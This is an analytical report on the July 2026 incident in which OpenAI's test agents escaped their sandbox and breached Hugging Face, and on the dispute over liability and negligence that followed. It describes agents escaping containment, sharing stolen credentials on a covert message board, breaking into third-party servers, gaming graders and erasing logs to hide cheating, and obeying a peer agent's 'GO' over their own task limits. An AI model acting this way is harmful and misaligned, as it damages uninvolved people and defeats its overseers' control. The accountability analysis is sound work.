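# Who is responsible for the harm done by OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident

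## What OpenAI's agents did and who was harmed

In July 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a browser. On the way, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone else's account at a service OpenAI has not named. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do any of this. From July to November 2026, lawyers, researchers, columnists and the companies themselves argued over who was responsible.

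Nearly all the public facts come from the companies involved. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on July 21 in a short notice, which it later updated. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. On August 26, OpenAI published a plain-language summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a long technical report that sets out the events by date and hour. The fullest record of the attack therefore comes from the company whose responsibility is in question.

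### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI uses such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it would need. Outside researchers devised ExploitGym and described it in a paper dated May 11, 2026. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, without the researchers who maintain it. For 198 of the tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer, according to the company's technical report, and some of those tasks may have no solution.

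The two models that worked on the tasks were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, and an unreleased internal research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few OpenAI staff used it. The research model drove most of the attack.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its public products, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI wanted to find out the most its models could do, and the filters would have hidden that. The main barrier between the agents and other people's computers was the test environment, or sandbox, a closed computer system meant to keep the agents off the internet.

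OpenAI deliberately left one opening in that system. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies. OpenAI hosted its own installation, which had the direct internet connection that the agents lacked.

### From July 8 to July 21

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, after agents in earlier runs had misused Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents again got Artifactory to pass their requests on to the open internet, this time through a flaw that JFrog did not know about. Later that day they rebuilt an improvised message board inside Artifactory, where agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged notes, files and credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and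 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, 700 of which later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks began to look for help outside. On July 9, one of them found an application on Modal running CyberGym, a related test of hacking ability. It took control of the application and found nothing there that solved its task, but the agents could now launch further attacks from it. The same day, agents found a password in a public archive of pasted text. The password was for an account at the unnamed service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and the agents started storing files in that account.

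By then the agents had inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted ExploitGym's data and solutions. On July 10 an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials (passwords or access tokens that anyone on the internet could read) in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials gave permission to write to the platform as well as read from it.

The break-in itself began on Saturday, July 11, when an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return some of the company's passwords when it processed the data. Eleven and a half hours later, an agent was running commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the agents went from that one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Through July 12, they collected more credentials and downloaded a private file of CyberGym data.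 Late that night they connected the captured Modal application to Hugging Face's private company network, and in the first hour of July 13 they copied source code through it.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, the first early on July 9 and the last on the afternoon of July 13. These figures come from a summary of the company's timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's own staff and AI tools had detected the intrusion and stopped it.

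The sources disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on July 21. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce flags by illegitimate means, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the intrusion did not raise their scores. Wijk and colleagues' explanation rests on better evidence, since Hugging Face had to reconstruct the motive from traces on its side. On either account, the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product of the agents' pursuit of a test result.

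When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but not which model was behind it or whose it was. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, wrote to ask Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored until July 20, the day after an internal alert. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) stressed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known of the break-in until a week after it happened.

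### The parties and their losses

Hugging Face suffered the most harm. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 18 million developers use its platform. OpenAI's report confirms that agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and gained complete control of at least one production machine. They obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, code storage, internal messaging system and private network, saw limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but nothing from it reached the live service. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its passwords and keys, and hire outside investigators. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure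 nor OpenAI's report gives a monetary figure for the loss.

The two companies' accounts differed at first on how far into Hugging Face's systems the agents got. In its July 21 notice, OpenAI said the agents had stolen the test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The security company SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points out that the later reconstruction corrected this. Network restrictions had kept the agents out of the main database, and they reached a smaller internal one instead.

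The agents also harmed some of Hugging Face's users, who had no dealings with OpenAI's test, though less than they harmed the company. According to Hugging Face, the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and technical records of search queries. The large CyberGym file that they downloaded on July 12 came from a user's private account. In other cases, agents put rows from a private dataset into a public one, or posted a private archive publicly in encrypted form. They also used people's exposed credentials to act under their names.

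Modal's customer, whom neither company names, lost control of the CyberGym application. An agent gained full control of the application's container (a sealed-off compartment on a shared machine). The agents then routed their traffic through it, so for several days attacks on Hugging Face came from that customer's software. The application accepted code from anyone on the internet without a password, which matters for the division of blame. Modal denies that it was a victim. It says that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached and that the intrusion affected no other customer's work. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) the same.

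Organization 1 runs a service for storing software packages. From July 9 to July 13, the agents used one customer's account to store stolen credentials, data and attack files. One GPT-5.6 agent also added a label to a repository the customer already had. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that account.

The list of affected account holders may be longer. In its July 28 update, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read the other two. The first two descriptions fit the Modal customer and the customer of Organization 1. If that is right, two more account holders have not been publicly identified by name or label.

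No account of the incident reports a break-in at JFrog. The agents attacked OpenAI's installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product. JFrog's loss was learning that Artifactory had serious flaws, which it then had to fix, and having to tell customers who run their own copies to upgrade. It has not presented itself as a victim. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praised OpenAI's cooperation and treated the incident as proof that suppliers must fix flaws faster. It also put the effort behind the attack at 3 million hours of work by GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

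OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which had gained administrator access to part of its research systems by July 19. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. These findings limit the harm considerably, because a corrupted package or model could have spread the attack to everyone who downloaded it.

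The confirmed losses are better supported than the denials of other harm. OpenAI has no reason to overstate what its agents took, and Hugging Face's records match its account on the main points. For most of those denials, the evidence is that the company concerned looked and found nothing. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and did not assess the extent of the intrusion. There are also signs that OpenAI's agents were active outside this incident. OpenAI mentions a few accounts that agents entered during other tests, and the security firm Asymmetric Security looked into reports that OpenAI agents had targeted Australian government sites and others between March and September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that some records in those cases had been erased or were inaccessible, so public information could not rule out access to sensitive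 data.

### Why responsibility is in dispute

When somebody breaks into a company's computers, the law can hold responsible the person who did it and anyone who ordered it. Here there is no obvious defendant of either kind. OpenAI's staff gave the agents hacking tasks, but the targets were the programs inside the test, and nobody chose Hugging Face. In its summary, OpenAI describes its agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents carried out the intrusion, but they are software. A program has no assets to pay damages, cannot be punished with prison, and is not a person who can be sued under American law.

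An AFP story published by Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), called the matter "an untested legal question". Nguyen and colleagues counter that AI companies benefit when the question looks new and difficult, and that investigators should start from the decisions of the people who built and ran the system. The official investigations and lawsuits that followed included inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They also included a suit by a public interest law group, which Lotz reported on September 29 in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

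"Responsible" can mean several things in this debate, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions. Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and it doesn't require a court. The duty to compensate is a matter of civil law, under which someone may have to pay for a loss even if they did nothing shameful. Criminal guilt is a finding by the state that someone committed an offence. It brings punishment and requires the strictest proof and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness.

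Questions of blame, compensation and criminal guilt can have different answers. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on July 31 that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that his company would not go to court for the time being. He was assigning blame without claiming compensation. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the federal computer crime statute. That is a question about guilt, and it would remain open even if OpenAI had paid for every loss.

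Most of the legal argument is about compensation, and it depends on four rules. Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A claimant alleging negligence must show what OpenAI should have done differently, so the case would centre on the safeguards it removed and the warnings it received. Strict liability is a duty to pay for the harm one's activity causes, however careful one was. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. If strict liability applied to testing hacking agents, the quality of OpenAI's precautions would not matter, and the dispute would be about whether the testing is dangerous enough to justify the rule.

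Vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. OpenAI's agents similarly did harm while carrying out its tasks, but the rule requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and an AI agent is not an employee. Comparative fault divides a loss among several parties, including the victim, according to each one's share of the blame. It is relevant here because the agents made use of a flawed product, an application without a password, and credentials that other people had left in public view. OpenAI could owe compensation under another rule and still argue that comparative fault should reduce the amount it pays.

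## Whether the agents or the company should be said to have acted

OpenAI and its critics agree on most of what happened in July but describe it differently. OpenAI describes AI models behaving in ways that nobody intended, and says it has studied why. Its critics describe a company running a dangerous test with too few safeguards, and say that talk about the models' behaviour distracts from that. The difference matters for a negligence claim because, if only the agents are said to have acted, the claimant has no human failure to point to.

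### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues a goal or uses means that its developer did not intend. The scenario combined impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their own tasks. OpenAI calls this combination rare and unexpected. The reading most favourable to the company is that it could have managed any one of these conditions but had no reason to expect all three together.

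The figures on unsolved tasks support part of this. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable, but an agent stuck on one faced the same difficulty either way.

OpenAI also varied how much written reasoning the agents could produce, and sometimes allowed far more than its products do. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to probe the test environment and join the message board. They rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI now plans to reward agents that report a broken task and stop.

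Messages from other agents could override an agent's own judgement of what its task allowed. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. It paused after noting in its written reasoning that its instructions covered the assigned target, "not external HF". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the post as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

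OpenAI traces these habits to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. Behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent, whether or not the developer wanted it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, used that control to change the time and was rewarded.

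OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating and probing of this kind had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this came from exercises in which agents benefited from collaborating through an official tool. The research model was also in training during the weeks when agents already had an improvised message board and internet access through Artifactory.

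OpenAI gives missing safeguards as a separate cause. After the incident, it built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI writes that this rate "can drop" more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, but it calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. Its coding product also uses a second model to review risky actions, and OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

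OpenAI's account of the causes is convincing. The company reviewed millions of model runs, and the agents' written reasoning supports its conclusions. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay critical of the company, quotes reasoning from Wijk and colleagues' independent report in which an agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope. The agent decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it", which matches two of OpenAI's three conditions.

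OpenAI has less support for its claim that the scenario was rare. Its own report describes three episodes from two months before the attack that involved blocked tasks, persistent agents and notes between agents. On May 8, an agent in training could not open the links it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to get out through Artifactory. On May 12, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay there.

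Other evidence also shows that the behaviour behind the July attack was not new, though the attack was exceptional in its scale and in the damage it did to another company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that models had "broken out of sandboxes before". In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

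### The objection to "rogue" and "misaligned"

Many news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", a phrase normally used for a person who breaks away from an organisation and acts alone. OpenAI uses the word "misaligned" to explain the agents' behaviour. Critics object that both terms direct blame at the machines instead of the people who built and ran them.

In July 2026, the Spanish technology writer Enrique Dans wrote in *La inteligencia artificial no «se rebeló»* that he saw no evidence that a conscious machine had decided to attack anyone. He argued that "going rogue" could only mean that the agents' strategy had diverged from what people intended. He attributed the episode to three ordinary failures: the goal did not include proper limits, the supposedly isolated system had a way out, and no fixed rule stopped a hacking agent from taking thousands of actions against real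 computers. Dans also argued that OpenAI gains from a story about a model so powerful that its makers can barely contain it, because it suggests that only a few large companies can be trusted with such systems.

Cybernetic Forests drew on the August reports to make a similar argument, pointing out that OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks that had no answer, gave the agents no way to quit, and left a route to the internet open. The essay calls the agents "off leash" instead of "rogue". It also disputes that there were 1,200 separate actors, since nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model. It uses the term "the system from nowhere" for descriptions that leave out the decisions behind a technology.

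Other writers are more concerned with the effect on the public. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune, argued that when people believe agents act autonomously, they feel less strongly that humans are responsible for them. The essay responded mainly to a different case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on a model from Anthropic, another AI developer, had invented online identities and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Ahmed borrowed the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who had used it earlier in the year to describe how designers, deployers and customers each blame someone else. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. *Ni piensa ni conspira* (Arrilucea, 2026) reported on an event where scientists warned that the way people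 talk about AI tools can affect how much responsibility companies take on.

López Blanco (2026) concluded in *La inteligencia artificial* that regulation should be directed at people rather than algorithms, because the risks come from the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI systems and not from any will in the machines.

Nguyen and colleagues turn the objection into advice for investigators. They reject the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that a model's output results from human decisions, not from any independent intent, knowledge or agency in the machine, and that OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits. They therefore warn that an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it".

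They propose replacing the concept of misalignment with "AI model hazards", which a report they wrote for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy describes as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. An investigator using this concept would ask who decided to leave the route through Artifactory open, what they knew, and who had the power to close it, much as a factory inspector would ask about a missing guard on a machine. Nguyen and colleagues support this approach with a 64-day sequence of warnings and decisions at OpenAI, which bears on whether the company was careless.

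Lawyers also associate the word "rogue" with agency law, which governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, by the law firm Venable (2026), explains that a human agent who goes rogue and exceeds the authority the principal gave can be directly liable for the unauthorised act. The principal may still be bound if outsiders had reason to believe that the agent had authority, so the two often share liability or shift it between them. An AI agent cannot take on any of the liability, so if a court accepted the comparison and concluded that the agents had acted outside their authority, there would be no human agent to pay in the principal's place.

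That is a reason to be careful with the word "rogue", but the critics have not shown that it has protected OpenAI so far. Ahmed offers no evidence of how readers understand it. Nguyen and colleagues find talk of rogue agents in official inquiries, but those inquiries are aimed at OpenAI. Toh (2026) used the word in the title *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, but still asked the government to evaluate systemic failures.

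The charge also fits the word "misaligned" poorly. A model can only be misaligned with somebody's intentions, normally those of the company that trained it. The word is closer in meaning to "defective" than to "disobedient", and people do not usually excuse a manufacturer because its product was defective.

### Why an explanation is not an excuse

OpenAI had a hand in every cause it names in its account of the agents' behaviour. It chose to run ExploitGym, set how long the agents could work, trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, and connected supposedly separate agents to the same Artifactory installation. Explaining how these decisions contributed to the attack does not make them any less OpenAI's, even if nobody there wanted the attack.

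The findings about training could be the most damaging to OpenAI. They suggest that its own training had rewarded some of the methods the agents used in July. A claimant could use them to argue that the company made the dangerous behaviour more likely and held the records that would have revealed it. OpenAI also writes that cheating for reward is a long-standing problem in all the leading language models, and that it has studied it for a decade. This weakens the claim that the July events were unexpected, since a company has more reason to plan for a common fault than for a rare one.

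OpenAI could cite the hundredfold reduction as evidence that the customers' version of its technology is much safer than the version that attacked Hugging Face, while a claimant could cite it as evidence that the company already had an effective precaution and had not used it. The reduction also gives some support to Nguyen and colleagues' claim that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. That support is limited because a rate a hundred times lower is still above zero, and OpenAI runs a very large number of agents.

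OpenAI has two reasonable replies. The first is that it discovered the trends in training only after the incident, when it went back over old runs with monitoring tools it had improved for the purpose. It also devised the test behind the hundredfold figure afterwards. Both findings show what OpenAI could have learned before July, but not what it knew then. The second reply is that cheating is hard to distinguish from ingenuity in training, because developers often want a model to find shortcuts. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward-seeking tricks it has observed. These replies bear on how much care OpenAI took, but they don't change the fact that it trained the model.

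### Whether the conduct was predictable

Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Mogull (2026) argued in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the AI had gone rogue only to achieve its defined objective. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said of the Anthropic case that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

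The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not simply carrying out their instructions. The agent that hesitated before the "GO" message had correctly noted that its instructions did not extend to Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader would not notice the cheating. Software that was only following instructions would have had no reason to hide what it did. "Misaligned" is an accurate description of the agents because they pursued a good test result by means their instructions did not cover.

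Whether models have intentions is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted what they would do. Engineers misjudge floods, for example, even though rivers have no intentions. Nguyen and colleagues are right that model outputs result from human decisions, but so does every manufactured product, including those that failed in ways no careful maker could have foreseen. A claimant alleging negligence therefore needs separate evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

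There is a good deal of such evidence for the general tendency. METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often, as Fortune reported the day after OpenAI's admission. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explained that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy institute briefing, mentions media reports suggesting that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

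The form of the attack was harder to foresee. Agents in separate runs pooled their discoveries, combined flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and broke into a company that had no part in running the test. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In its briefing, IAPS treats the incident as a sign that developers struggle to control and contain such systems, a less confident view than that of Nguyen and colleagues.

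The word "conventional" therefore fits some of the failures but is doubtful for others. OpenAI concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that basic measures such as limiting each program's access and isolating systems matter as much as ever. Giving many agents one shared credential, as OpenAI did until early July, was a conventional weakness. But an attack in which agents persuaded one another to abandon their tasks has no obvious precedent in ordinary computer security.

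Some agents refused to take part, which shows that the same training did not lead every copy of a model to do the same thing. OpenAI therefore could not have predicted what any particular agent would do, but it did not need to, because a company running thousands of agents has to plan for the worst of them, even if most would behave well. The agents also shared a message board, where one agent's discovery was available to all the others. Copies of one model can also share a weakness, and Cybernetic Forests observes that running 1,000 agents can mean a chance to make the same mistake 1,000 times.

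Nguyen and colleagues have a good case for beginning with management's decisions, but to judge those decisions, an investigator has to know what the models were likely to do. Much of the evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble, including the rewarded cheating and the rise in probing, comes from studying how the models behaved and why.

### What OpenAI accepts

Judging by what OpenAI has published, it is unfair to accuse the company of using its models' misalignment to deny responsibility. It acknowledged on July 21 that its own models had driven the break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its August summary, OpenAI wrote that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be" and that "this incident should never have occurred". It accepted that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to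 all its internal tests, and that weaknesses in its response to early warning signs had contributed to the incident.

The critics' concern is more plausible as a prediction about OpenAI's legal defence. OpenAI admits to shortcomings but does not concede that it broke a legal duty or owes anyone compensation. Several of its phrases, including "outlier scenario" and "dangerous actions that no human directed", could help it argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, even if it meant them sincerely.

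In the technical report it published on August 26, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A claimant would notice the difference, because OpenAI comes much closer to admitting carelessness when it says that it ought to have acted sooner than when it says only that it had the opportunity.

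## The case that OpenAI was careless

To win a negligence claim in an American court, a claimant must prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. OpenAI's admission that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" helps show a breach but doesn't settle the other three points. California's lawsuit goes further than the admission, alleging that the attack was completely predictable, according to Telecompaper's *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models*. A non-profit's lawsuit also goes further, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

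### Duty

Duty is the easiest element to prove. OpenAI is based in California, where the Civil Code holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, but OpenAI's own software did the damage while running on OpenAI's machines.

Courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty partly by asking whether it could have foreseen harm to someone in the claimant's position. OpenAI could argue that it owed no duty to Hugging Face, which had no part in its test, but Hugging Face was a more likely target than most. On May 13, an agent in training guessed that a missing file came from Hugging Face and used an exposed credential to look for it there. On May 26, agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the platform, as well as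 the relay described earlier. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these events with the July break-in, and it has not said when its staff learned of them.

### What OpenAI saw and what it did

Whether OpenAI breached its duty of care depends on what it knew and when. The table is based on the company's technical report. Its last column shows the number of days until July 11, when an agent first extracted passwords from a Hugging Face server.

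| Date | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did | Days to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Nothing that it has reported. Agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. | Nothing that it has reported | 60–59 |
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. | Nothing that it has reported | 46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. | 14 |
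| July 5 | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. | Took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials | 6 |
| July 5–6 | The flaw that had given agents administrator access | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential, blocked the flawed routes and told JFrog | 6–5 |
| July 7 | No new warning that it has reported | Restarted the hacking tests | 4 |
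| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the test environment | 9 days after |
| July 23–29 | One more version of the research model still running | Shut down the model family on July 23, stopped related training on July 25 and shut down the remaining version on July 29 | 12–18 days after |

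OpenAI is the only source for most of these entries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation.

The June 27 decision is the most damaging fact for OpenAI, because people looked at the problem and chose to let the test continue. They already knew that supposedly separate agents were communicating and using Artifactory to move around the network. They apparently missed the more serious fact that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on the evening of June 26. The agents kept using that access until July 4. OpenAI describes the June 27 decision in the text of its technical report, but omits it from the report's table of key events and from the timeline in its plain-language summary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the decision among the signs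 that the company "missed and failed to act on".

By July 5, OpenAI was treating the matter as a security incident, and its repairs closed the flaw it had found. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. OpenAI does not say who or what made them, but if it was the agents, they were still looking for a way out the day before the hacking tests restarted. The agents were back on the internet within little more than a day of that restart. They rebuilt the message board by writing their messages into the names of folders, which Artifactory let them create without logging in.

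OpenAI's executives may have had an earlier and more general warning. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the attack. According to the key passage, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

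Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects the story to be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. He compares it to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, which Ford sold in the 1970s despite evidence that its fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. The emails would help a claimant by showing that the concern had reached the top of the company. But the model that drove the attack was never meant for release, so a claimant would have to show that the employees were worried about tests like this one.

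### The 64-day sequence

Nguyen and colleagues describe these events as "a 64-day sequence of operational failures", from the team's observation around May 26 to the last shutdown on July 29. That count includes 18 days after the break-in began. Only the 46 days before it bear on whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in.

The later delay did less harm than the total suggests. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by July 13, so nothing OpenAI did after that date could have protected it from the break-in. OpenAI also began stopping ExploitGym on July 19, which Nguyen and colleagues leave out when they write that it did not shut down the research models until July 23. The slow response still left files containing stolen credentials in public storage until OpenAI began removing them, and it gave other agents time to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems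 on July 19.

Nguyen and colleagues wrongly include figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for June 27. Those figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who worked mainly from transcripts of July 7 to 13, after the rebuild had wiped the first message board. Nobody has published the size of the board that the on-call staff saw in June. Nguyen and colleagues also write that OpenAI "ignored" the warning signs in May, but they infer this from its silence. OpenAI reports what the team observed but not what the team did next.

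The case against OpenAI is stronger if it counts only the days before the break-in, although the number is smaller. OpenAI had increasingly clear warnings in that time. The first was a sign 46 days before the break-in, which one team may not have understood. Fourteen days before, there was an alert that OpenAI's responders traced to the right test. Six days before, OpenAI found that someone had taken over Artifactory.

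### What reasonable care required

American judges often explain reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. A defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

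Nobody can put reliable figures into the formula for OpenAI, but we can see how its terms changed. P may have looked small in late May. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had found a new flaw in Artifactory and used it to take control, so the chance that they would find another was much higher. L was potentially large because the agents were good at breaking into computers and Artifactory was connected to the internet. On July 7, B was the burden of keeping the hacking tests off until the agents could no longer get out through Artifactory.

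OpenAI could reply that these tests serve safety and that delaying them also harms the public. That is a fair argument against stopping the tests for months but a weak one against a pause of a few days, especially as OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment within about a day of the July 19 alert. A claimant could make only limited use of the removal, because federal and Californian rules of evidence generally bar using repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness. A court may admit them if the defendant claims that the repair was not feasible.

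Better monitoring would have been a smaller burden still. OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before July it was using these monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. Extending the monitors to those tests would have used more computing power, but OpenAI can hardly call the precaution unreasonable when it was already taking it elsewhere.

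Outside experts have made similar criticisms. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks a developer should reassess a long-running task, and decide whether to continue it, whenever the agents gain new abilities or tools. By that standard, OpenAI should have reassessed the whole test after the discovery on July 5, as well as repairing Artifactory. Hugging Face's Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, that checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Delangue speaks for the victim, but Forlini also judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate after reading the company's own report.

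### Whether the exact flaw had to be foreseeable

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and no company can repair a flaw before someone discovers it. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents chained together several of these flaws to bypass the restrictions.

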